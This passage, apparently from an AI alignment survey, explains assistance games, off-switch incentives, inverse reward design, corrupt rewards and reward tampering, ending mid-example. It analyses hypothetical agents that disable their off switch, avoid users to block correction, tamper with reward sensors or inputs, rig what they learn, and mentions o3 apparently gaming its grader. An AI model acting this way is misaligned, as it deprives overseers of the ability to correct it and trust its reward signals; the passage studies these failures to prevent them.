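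They find a second flaw, which is harder to fix. IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently, as though nobody were watching. But making a cup of coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make one. The person would teach better by explaining the steps, showing the robot where the spare coffee is and letting it try, even if the first cups are undrinkable. Standard IRL can't model this kind of teaching, because it assumes that the person isn't trying to teach and that the robot only watches.

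### One reward and two players

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the demonstration with a game, now usually called an assistance game. It has these parts:

- a set of world states, s
- separate sets of actions for the human and the robot, written a_H and a_R
- transition probabilities, T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R)
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters, θ, and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)
- a prior probability for each starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ

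At the start, chance picks a state and a θ from the prior. The human sees θ and the robot does not. At every step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both aim to maximise the same quantity:

expected value of Σₜ γᵗ × R(sₜ, a_H,ₜ, a_R,ₜ; θ)

For the coffee drinker, θ could be "coffee" or "tea", with a reward of 1 when the person gets the right drink.

The robot's policy depends only on the states and actions it has observed, so the robot tries to maximise the shared reward, which is the principal's utility, without ever observing it. The robot therefore has no reward sensor to take control of, though it may still be able to corrupt the evidence it learns from, as the next section explains. The game assumes that the person has a fixed θ and knows it. The four-café problem in the previous section drops the second assumption, and a later section examines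 the first.

Games in which two players hold different information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an assistance game reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state is partly hidden. With 100 world states and 10 possible values of θ, the POMDP has 1,000 states. They also show that the robot needs to remember only its current probabilities for θ, not the rest of the past. But the solution is the best the human and robot could do if they agreed on their strategies beforehand, which people rarely get to do with a robot.

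### Why a person might teach

In one example, a person who wants office supplies makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, while a robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49. An expert who considers only their own output makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour concludes that θ is below 0.5. It cannot learn more, so it does best by acting on the average of the remaining values, 0.25. It makes 90 staples, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92.

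If the person makes one of each instead, their own items are worth 1. The robot concludes that they value the two items equally and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 in total. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

Making one of each is best when 51 exceeds both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), so when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5. So when a robot assumes it is watching an expert, the person can sometimes do better by not acting like one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to do this.

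They tested the idea in a grid world. A simulated person steered a robot for the first half of the available steps, and the robot then started from a random square and steered itself. The reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, each strongest near a particular spot. The robot inferred the weights by maximum-entropy IRL. In the example they illustrate, an expert demonstration goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstration visits both areas of high reward. It chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

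φ(τ) · θ − η × ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

Here φ(τ) is the total of each feature along the trajectory, and φ_θ is the total the robot would expect from someone with weights θ. The first term is the reward collected while teaching. The second penalises a misleading demonstration, and η sets the trade-off.

Across 500 random sets of weights, the instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures: the reward the robot lost by acting on its inferred weights, the distance between the inferred and true weights, and the difference in the behaviour those weights imply. The F statistic, which compares the difference between the methods with random variation, was above 962 for each measure (p < 0.0001). The advantage is very reliable, although F does not measure how much reward it gained. Some of the gaps were larger with 3 features than with 10, presumably because three weights are easier to teach.

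Teaching worked best when the robot expected the person to be moderately rational. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that lead to the same trajectory. The teacher here was an algorithm that knew exactly how the robot learned, which a real person would have to guess.

### Asking before acting

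Suppose a household robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to its owner wanting coffee and 0.4 to its owner wanting tea. The reward is 1 for the right drink and −1 for the wrong one, and asking reduces the reward by 0.1 because it interrupts the owner.

| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Serve coffee | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2 |
| Serve tea | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2 |
| Ask, then serve what the owner wants | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 |

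A robot that fits a reward function first and then optimises it might store the averages, 0.2 for coffee and −0.2 for tea. Given those numbers, it serves coffee. Asking looks like a waste of 0.1, because its plan has no way to express that the answer could change the rewards. An assistant keeps both possibilities in its plan, so it can count on serving tea if the owner says tea. (The sandwich drone in the second section needed to consider its future beliefs for the same reason.)

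If the robot were more than 95% sure of the drink, it should not ask, because the answer would help less than the interruption would hurt. If the owner answered correctly with probability q, asking and then obeying would be worth 2q − 1.1, which beats 0.2 only if q is above 0.65.

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, compares the two approaches in general. Shah explained the argument on the reinforcement learning podcast TalkRL. Reward learning uses one module to infer what people want and another to act on the result. Assistance combines both jobs in a single policy.

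His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. The robot doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so an assistant can plan to make the crust, wait for Alice, ask which filling she wants and then finish the pie. The two-module design can't form this plan, because the first module finishes learning before the second begins to act. Alternating between the modules, say every ten steps, doesn't fix the problem, since neither accounts for what the other will do later.

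An assistant also has a reason to ask only useful questions. A module that only learns the reward function might ask Alice where she would want to hide if aliens landed, since her answer is part of that function. An assistant would wait to ask until it had some reason to expect aliens. The assistant can also learn from what people do while it helps them. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch a mixing bowl straight away, whereas a standard IRL robot watches her bake a whole pie before helping with the next.

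These advantages disappear if all communication takes place before the robot acts. Shah and colleagues show that assistance is then equivalent to reward learning. For example, if the robot asks a single round of questions and then does a single task, reward learning works as well as assistance, provided the robot keeps its uncertainty about the reward until the questions are over.

### Letting the owner say no

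The robot could also start making coffee without asking and let its owner stop it. Suppose serving nothing is worth 0, and the owner stops the robot exactly when it is making the wrong drink. Leaving the off switch alone is then worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, while disabling it and serving coffee is worth 0.2. A robot with a fixed reward of 0.2 for coffee would prefer to disable the switch, because it would lose 0.2 if stopped.

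Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, shows more generally that uncertainty about utility gives a machine an incentive to seek human supervision. In the example, the incentive comes from what the owner knows. Let p be the robot's probability that coffee is right, and q the probability that the owner judges the drink correctly. The two options are then worth

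- leave the switch alone: p × q − (1 − p) × (1 − q) = p + q − 1
- disable it and serve coffee: 2p − 1

Suppose an action is worth 1 if it is good for the owner and −1 if it is bad, and being switched off is worth 0. If p is the robot's probability that the action is good, and q is the probability that the owner judges it correctly, the robot should leave its off switch enabled whenever q is greater than p. At p = 0.6, it should defer to an owner who is right 80% of the time. As the robot becomes more confident in its estimate of what the owner wants, it has less reason to accept correction. If p reaches 0.99 after months of learning and the owner is right 95% of the time, the robot's expected reward is 0.94 for accepting correction and 0.98 for ignoring it.

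That is fine if the robot really is right 99% of the time, because the owner then gets more good drinks. It is dangerous if the robot is overconfident, which is when the off switch matters most. Hadfield-Menell's thesis finds a similar tension in a model where a person gives a robot orders. The robot must sometimes disobey to improve on what the person could achieve alone. But if its model of the person's preferences leaves out something they care about, it may keep making mistakes indefinitely.

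A bad prior can cause the same trouble. Suppose the owner wants tea, but the robot puts the probability of that at 1% and thinks the owner misspeaks 10% of the time. The robot doesn't ask, because one answer could not change its choice of drink. If the owner demands tea anyway, the probability rises to 8% after the first demand, 45% after the second and 88% after the third, so an owner who keeps demanding tea eventually gets it. If the robot had started with a probability of zero, no number of demands would raise it.

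Designers can reduce this risk by giving many hypotheses a little probability, but they can't include preferences they haven't thought of. They could also build a robot that always obeys the off switch, whatever it calculates. This would protect the owner from an overconfident robot, though the owner would sometimes miss out on good coffee. But it relies on a rule, and the robot's uncertainty was supposed to make such rules unnecessary.

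### A written reward as evidence

Designers leave things out of handwritten reward functions too. Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell's thesis also covers, treats the written function as evidence about what the designer wants. It takes into account the environment the designer had in mind and uses the Boltzmann rule:

P(designer writes r | true utility u) ∝ exp(β × u(behaviour that r produces in that environment))

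Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible utility function. This is why the earlier discussion of feedback as a choice included written reward functions.

For example, a designer who has tested a robot only on paved streets gives it a reward of 10 for fetching coffee and −1 for every step. The robot later finds a short cut through a flower bed that saves four steps. If it treats the written reward as its goal, it tramples the flowers, because the short cut scores 4 more than the pavement.

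If the robot treats the function as evidence of what the designer wants, reading it should not change the robot's beliefs about flower beds. On the test streets, the function produced equally good behaviour whether or not the designer cared about flowers, so both kinds of designer were equally likely to write it. If the robot already thought there was a 20% chance that trampling flowers reduces the true reward by 50, the expected reward of the short cut is 4 − 0.2 × 50 = −6 relative to the pavement, so the robot goes round.

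This only works if the robot can tell a flower bed from a pavement and knows that the test streets had no flower beds. It also needs a sensible prior about flowers, because with a 5% chance of harm instead of 20%, the short cut would come out 1.5 ahead. Inverse reward design makes the robot cautious about the right things, but how cautious it is depends on that prior, which someone has to supply.

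Hadfield-Menell gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of someone's preferences eventually causes arbitrarily large losses. The problem arises when the things the description includes compete for resources with the things it omits. One remedy is to let the designer keep revising the reward. Treating each version as evidence of those preferences makes this possible.

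### Building houses in Minecraft

An ideal assistant has to track the probability of every possible reward function and plan for how future observations might change those probabilities. The POMDP reduction still requires this, and its planner must also choose a rule for what the human would do under every θ. With five human actions and ten values of θ, there are 5¹⁰ such rules, or nearly ten million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem of choosing among these rules by using the fact that the human has full information.

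Experiments nevertheless stayed small, with fewer than 20 possible goals, until *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced an assistance game set in Minecraft. A person wants to build a particular house on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. The assistant can't see the plan, which could be for any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The pair gains a point for each correct change to a block and loses a point for each incorrect one, whoever makes it.

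An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, its guesses about the house were usually wrong, so it usually lost points when it built. The shared score also depended on the human's actions, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the assistant's.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding the assistant only for the blocks it placed, which helped slightly. But they warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might earn more reward by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

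AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the hidden plan and the person's next move. A search algorithm like the one in DeepMind's AlphaZero then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. Training AssistanceZero also required a simulated human. Simulated humans that only maximised reward built much faster than real people, and ones that only imitated recordings from 18 sessions with five people built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning matched people best.

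| Assistant | Blocks the simulated human placed or broke | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict human builders, then to imitate an expert assistant | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

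The imitation-trained assistant is a fairly weak baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, because it is hard to judge a single move such as a step to the left. The results therefore show that assistance games can work with an enormous number of goals, but not that they beat the usual way of training chatbots. Minecraft also makes the reward easy to define once someone has chosen a house, whereas most requests to an assistant don't specify the goal in such detail.

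For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest having one model play a user with a task and a second model judge whether the task was completed. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions over several turns, and little to gain from fooling the simulated user, because the judge would score the conversation against the real task. For programming, hidden tests could serve as the judge. The judge's score for the whole conversation would replace human ratings of individual answers, so the method relies on the judge being hard to fool.

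### Learning to work together

A theoretical solution to an assistance game assumes that both players already know their strategies. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who have to learn to coordinate. In every round, the person has a new preference and takes an action, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive a reward. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant sees the reward after each round.

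With ten preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, possible pairs of strategies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee. The players' average reward is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that shrinks to zero over many rounds. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless two classes of computational problem that are widely believed to differ are the same.

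The assistant can use quite general learning methods, but the person has to compute good strategies for both players from their past preferences and then play their own part, switching strategies rarely enough for the assistant to keep up. Few people would do this for a small request such as getting a coffee. The guarantee also holds only if the sequence of preferences is fixed in advance. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn if later preferences depend on earlier rounds, as they would if its help changed what the person wanted.

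### When the robot expects a teacher

A robot that expects the person to teach can be easier to correct than one that expects the person to act as if alone. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot building one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person places the third block and the robot the fourth. The wide shape needs both blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

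Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. The person puts a block at the side. An IRL robot assumes that someone building the wide shape would always do this and someone building the tall shape would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or one-third, and the robot puts its block on top. If the person had started with a block on top, the robot would have given the tall shape a probability of 1. Whenever the robot's initial probability for the tall shape is more than two-thirds, the person can't get the wide one, however rational the robot assumes they are.

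If a robot expects the person to teach it, it reasons one step further. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, because that would have made the goal clear even to an IRL robot. So when the person puts the block at the side, the robot infers that they want the wide shape and completes it. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning gives an optimal solution whenever each goal has its own signal and the person loses no reward by sending it. Finding that solution takes about as much computation as planning with a known goal.

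Critics of such robots worry that they depend too heavily on the person trying to teach. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the robot gives the person more control over the outcome whether or not its model is accurate. In their example, with the wide shape at 0.2 and players who make no building errors, these are the chances of ending up with the right shape:

| What the person does | IRL robot | Robot that expects teaching |
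|---|---|---|
| Builds as though alone | 80% | 60% |
| Teaches | 80% | 100% |

Someone who wants the tall shape and isn't teaching puts their block at the side half the time. When they do, a robot that interprets the move as teaching builds the wrong shape. This robot therefore gives more control to people who know how it will interpret them and does worse for those who don't. The reply seems right about corrigibility, since a person who works out the signals can always get what they want, but it doesn't remove the worry about first-time users.

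The losses can be much larger when people use their actions purely as a code. Hadfield-Menell's thesis finds that a person and a robot can learn extremely well this way, but can also do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes the actions differently from how the person encoded them.

Another response is to stop inferring rewards. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) argues that even slightly wrong reward functions can make an assistant harmful. It instead trains assistants to increase a person's empowerment, which is roughly how much the person's actions affect what happens later. Shallow Review's *Assistance games, assistive agents*, an overview of research, also lists a project on training language-model agents to empower people. An empowering robot might put both tea and coffee within reach and let its owner choose. This avoids serving the wrong drink, but sometimes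 the owner would prefer that the robot make the coffee.

### Formal assistants and trained ones

The theory describes a machine that calculates probabilities over rewards and acts optimally on them, but the neural networks that developers train may do neither. On TalkRL, Shah distinguished between how a system is trained and what it does once trained. Training on ordinary human feedback could produce a model that behaves like an assistant, for instance by asking about the pie filling, without being trained in an assistance game. Training in an assistance game also does not guarantee that the network will pursue the human's reward in new situations.

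AssistanceZero is somewhat encouraging because it did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off its search and let the network choose actions directly. Training had evidently taught the network itself to assist well. But the test houses came from the same collection as the training houses, so the tests reveal little about what the network would do when its learned habits conflict with the person's goal. A language model trained against a judge could also learn to seek the judge's approval, as OpenAI's o3 appears to have done with its grader.

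Lawrence Chan, who worked on the four-café problem as a student, writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) that assistance games never gained much traction. By 2022 the default in AI was RLHF, in which no human acts alongside the machine. Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and not very fruitful as theory.

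AssistanceZero weakens his first criticism because it handles far more goals than earlier methods and helped real people. But it did so in a game with a ready-made collection of houses and an exact score. Laidlaw and colleagues published only a sketch of their plan for language models.

How much the second criticism matters depends on what one wants from the theory. Shah said that he did not plan to develop the mathematics further but would keep arguing that AI systems should reason as the theory describes, combining learning with acting. Developers can follow that advice without solving a game, for example by having raters reward a chatbot for asking a useful question before it starts work. They would then have to rely on the raters to judge well when a question is worth asking, without the explicit probabilities that the coffee robot used to decide this.

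## Learners that can change their own evidence

A robot in an assistance game never sees its reward, so it has no reward signal to take over. But it still has to use evidence to learn what the person wants, and its own actions often affect that evidence. The robot with the feedback button, for example, treated reward as evidence and still taped the button down. An agent can fail in this way even if it knows that its sensors can be wrong and has plenty of time to learn.

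### A robot in the shower

Everitt and colleagues study the problem with a corrupt reward MDP. This is an ordinary MDP with a true reward function and, for each state s, a corruption function C_s that turns the true reward into the number the agent observes:

observed reward in s = C_s(true reward in s)

The relation is the same as that between inner and observed reward, but the agent now acts for many steps. Its regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knows the environment completely. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across all the possible environments.

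In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then outputs the maximum reward. This error is the same on every visit, so it doesn't average out as ordinary noise would.

Suppose the robot can stand in the shower, where the sensor reads 1, or bake cakes in the kitchen, where it reads 0.8. Possible explanations for these readings include that the sensor fails in the shower and that it fails in the kitchen.

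| Place | Sensor reading | True reward if the sensor fails in the shower | True reward if the sensor fails in the kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

A robot that always bakes loses nothing in the first case and 0.8 per step in the second, and these losses are reversed for a robot that always showers. A robot that divides its time equally between the two loses 0.4 per step in both cases, and no other policy has a lower worst-case loss. More experience doesn't help, because the readings are the same in both cases.

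The no-free-lunch theorem generalises this example. If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, each environment has a counterpart with the same readings, in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r. A policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Everitt and colleagues prove that any policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the worst policy's. The robot can learn only if its designers can assume something about how its sensors fail.

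### When reward is only evidence

Everitt and colleagues then make the problem much easier by assuming that the designers can guarantee accurate rewards in some safe states, such as the laboratory, and that only a few of the other states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Even then, for some sets of possible environments, an agent that maximises observed reward has a worst-case regret close to the maximum. The same is true of an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence about it.

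The second agent's failure is more surprising. Suppose a building has 100 rooms with readings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and at most two readings are false. Once the robot has visited every room, it can learn nothing more, since going back to a room only repeats the reading. It then settles in the room that its prior favours. If it suspects that the reading of 1 is false, it might choose the room that reads 0.99. But the sensor could be wrong in that room, and the true reward there could be close to zero. The robot would see the same readings and make the same choice.

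This result describes the worst case. If sensor failures were spread randomly over the rooms, the 0.99 reading would be correct at least 98% of the time. Everitt and colleagues reply that in practice the corrupt states tend to be the ones the agent prefers. They cite an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. The agent preferred the lagoon because the score there was misleadingly high.

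When better evidence is unavailable, one suggestion is to use a quantilising agent, which picks at random among the states with high readings. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible activities have readings of at least 0.9, and at most 10 of the 1,000 readings are false. An activity chosen at random from those 100 has at least a 90% chance of having a true reading, so its expected true reward is at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. An agent that always chooses the activity with the highest reading might get almost nothing if that reading is false. The guarantee requires high readings to be much more common than false ones. Ordinary random exploration doesn't provide this guarantee, because random actions can keep leading the agent back to a corrupt state.

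### Decoupled feedback

The underlying difficulty is that the agent gets a reading of a state's reward only while it is in that state. The robot can learn the reward for standing in the shower only while it stands there, and its sensor fails there. Decoupled feedback lets an agent in one state receive a reading of another state's reward. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether it should stand in the shower.

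Suppose the kitchen and shower each have a true reward of 0 or 1, and the sensor fails in at most one of them. It reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| True reward of kitchen and shower | If each room reports only on itself | If each room reports on both and the reports agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Possible, with no fault | Possible |
| 0 and 0 | Possible, with a fault in the shower | Ruled out |
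| 1 and 1 | Possible, with a fault in the kitchen | Ruled out |
| 1 and 0 | Ruled out | Ruled out |

In the last column, every hypothesis except the top one would require faults in both rooms.

More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most q states are corrupt and the agent can reach every state, it can learn the true reward function when it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states. With more than 2q states, the correct readings always outnumber the false ones. In either case, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence tends to zero.

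Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet this condition only when there is no corruption. Cooperative IRL, the original form of the assistance game, comes closer, but a person's actions mostly provide evidence about places they can soon reach. Suppose a robot always sees its owner trying to stay in a certain room. The owner may like the room, or they may be trying to leave while the robot's camera misreads them. If the robot is also unsure how reliably the owner's actions work, both explanations can predict the same movements. A robot that considers camera faults unlikely will keep choosing the room, even if the owner hates it.

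Some researchers had argued that a robot with no incentive to corrupt its evidence would be safe, and others that it would be as vulnerable as a reinforcement learner. The example shows that such a robot can be misled, although Everitt and colleagues found this example harder to construct than the shower example.

Stories and careful human evaluations are better sources by this standard, because people can describe a shower from anywhere. But the majority vote corrects only errors that depend on where the agent is. If the owner wrongly believes that showers are good for robots, the robot will receive the same wrong evaluation in every room.

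### Tampering with the reward function or its inputs

An agent may reach a corrupt state by accident, but it may also have a reason to create one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that the computer storing a general-purpose agent's rewards is part of the agent's environment.

Even if the agent gets no chance to tamper during training, it could later come to believe that this mechanism produced its past rewards, according to that 2025 paper.

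*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the mechanism that produces the reward into a program that calculates it and the information the program receives. An agent tampers with the reward function if it rewrites the program or improperly influences the feedback used to train the program. It tampers with the inputs if it gives the program misleading information, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination.

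They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which have nodes for the agent's decisions, its rewards and other variables, and arrows from each variable to those it can affect. However capable an agent is, it can have an incentive to influence a variable only if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to its reward. Even when such a path exists, the incentive may be absent, depending on the probabilities and reward values.

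For a standard reinforcement learner, a path leads from its action through the future reward function to its future reward. In one gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its reward at each step is

w_diamond × diamonds in the area + w_rock × rocks in the area

Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks. The designer wants weights of 1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the program starts with them reversed. Meeting the user corrects the weights, and the agent can also flip either one by standing on a certain square.

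| Agent | What it does | Final reward per step from the program | Final reward per step by the designer's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learner | Sets both weights to 1 and brings everything | 3 | −1 |
| Uses its current reward function and plans for later changes | Avoids the user and brings the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Lets the user correct it and brings the diamond | 1 | 1 |
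| Learns the intended reward function from the user | Goes to the user at once and brings the diamond | – | 1 |

The agents in the middle two rows judge every possible future by their current reward function, so they gain nothing from installing one that gives higher rewards. An agent that foresees changes predicts that a new function would alter its later actions, so it has a reason to protect the current one, even from the user. An agent that ignores changes plans as though its function will never change, so it neither seeks correction nor avoids it. This makes it easier to correct than the agent that foresees changes, but worse at protecting its reward function from accidents.

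The proofs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people or other machines could inspect the reward function, an agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

The agent in the last row treats the user's input as evidence about a reward function it cannot change, as in cooperative IRL. Under similar assumptions, its only incentive regarding that input is to make it more informative. This is usually welcome, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it could lead an agent to interrogate the user forcefully. The agent also needs an accurate model of how the user's input depends on what they want. The designers have to supply this model, because the agent never observes the intended reward function and so can't learn the model from the data. The Boltzmann rule models how a person makes choices, so it doesn't cover a recording that the agent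 has doctored. The value reinforcement learner's consistency condition was an attempt to avoid needing a model of doctored input.

Another design has the agent use the reward function it would have learned if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going straight to the user and staying there. The agent has to predict what people would have done in that case, but it doesn't need a model of how their input reflects their wishes. However, it may ignore a real correction that people would not have made in the imagined case.

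Different remedies are needed when the agent can change the reward function's inputs. In another gridworld, an agent sees only four squares at a time and can stick pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. The standard agent covers all four squares with fake diamonds and then goes to the goal area. One remedy is to base the reward on the entire history, which includes the agent's visits to the place where it gets the pictures. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, there is always a history-based reward function that rewards only that policy, although a designer who could write down the policy would have little need for the reward function.

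Hibbard's model-based agents would avoid sticking pictures of diamonds on their lenses, because their models can represent the pictured diamonds as fake. But their reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.1) could represent a 90% chance that the diamond is in the goal area before retraining, and a 10% chance afterward. The old reward function would then reward the opposite of what it rewarded before.

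Everitt and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, designers can combine these principles to remove both incentives. Designers still need a good reward function, and the analysis doesn't establish that a trained neural network will pursue the objective in the diagram.

### Reward modelling and cooperative IRL

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the same kind of diagram for reward modelling and cooperative IRL. Both diagrams include the person's hidden preferences, θ, and an agent that can learn while it acts, but they differ in how θ affects the reward.

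| | Reward modelling | Cooperative IRL |
|---|---|---|
| Path from θ to the reward | θ → feedback → reward | θ → reward |
| What the person provides | Feedback that trains the reward model | Actions that the robot observes |
| What this affects directly | Later rewards | The next state of the world |
| Whether the agent sees its rewards | Yes | No, not even at the end |

In reward modelling, the agent's actions can affect the supervisor's feedback, which in turn affects the agent's reward. The agent can therefore get more reward by persuading its supervisor to give generous feedback. In cooperative IRL, θ determines the reward directly, so misleading the robot about θ would not increase its reward. This causal difference distinguishes an agent whose goal is the output of a reward model from one that treats human input as evidence.

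In cooperative IRL, however, the person's actions also change the world, so the robot has another way to affect the reward, by influencing what the person does. A robot may have an incentive to get its owner to hold a door open because this helps with the task, regardless of what it reveals about the owner's preferences. The 2021 result that an agent only has an incentive to seek more informative input doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the input has no direct effect on the world.

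### Learning processes that an agent can rig

Armstrong and colleagues describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function after a complete history. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function, averaged over possible histories, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is riggable, and the agent can steer what it learns.

An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition. The environment, μ, fixes the probability of each reward function, and the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

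P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The chess agent that could swap its reward functions before a coin toss shows that the reverse is false.

In their main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer as the right reward function. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1.

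| Action | Payoff by the banker's function | Payoff by the doctor's function | Function the child adopts | Payoff by that function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 10 − 1 = 9 | 1 − 1 = 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father is better by 1 whichever reward function is right. The child still asks the mother, because that selects the function that is easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function it might learn. They also prove that any riggable process can lead to such a choice under some relabeling of its reward functions.

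Whether the child can rig the process depends on what the parents might say. If they always agree but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either one reveals the same fact about the world, so the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, asking either one gives an even chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask determines the answer.

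Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a gridworld version of the problem. The father is nearer than the mother, each step reduces the reward by 0.1, and an agent that asks neither parent assigns each career a probability of one half. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct and compared the standard agent with a counterfactual one, which uses the answer she would give if the agent went straight to her.

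| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Reward it expects | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the banker's money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent coin tosses | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
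| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top row, the agent makes a pointless trip to hear an answer it can already predict, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. For the same reason, it avoids asking in the next row.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone puts in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write one and put it there itself. If the agent is instead told to maximise the reward function someone would have written had it never been switched on, a forged note is no evidence of what that function is. But people often want to change their instructions later, and Armstrong and colleagues expect that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be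 riggable, so preventing rigging requires settling a great deal in advance.

The causal diagrams describe much the same ideal as Armstrong and colleagues do, in which the learner's reward function depends on something that the agent's actions cannot change. The diagrams divide observations into states, which the reward function evaluates, and data, which provide evidence about the reward function, while Armstrong and colleagues put everything into one history.

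All versions of the child's problem can have the same variables and arrows, so a diagram in which the parent's answer determines the reward function cannot distinguish the riggable version from the harmless one. The algebraic condition can, but it requires the probabilities. Even without probabilities, a diagram can rule out an incentive for a whole class of designs.

In the 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an uninfluenceable process as one whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Armstrong and colleagues call that property unriggability, and it would allow the chess agent to swap its reward functions. The designs that the 2021 paper recommends as uninfluenceable do meet the stricter condition.

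### Approval and self-grading in trained agents

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) was an early practical attempt to decouple feedback. A supervisor rates how good an action is, taking its long-term consequences into account, and the agent maximises approval one action at a time. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks the supervisor about the other, and learns only from the answer.

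Suppose a robot is equally likely to fetch coffee, which deserves an approval of 1, or to knock its feedback sensor, which deserves 0. Knocking the sensor adds 10 to the next reading.

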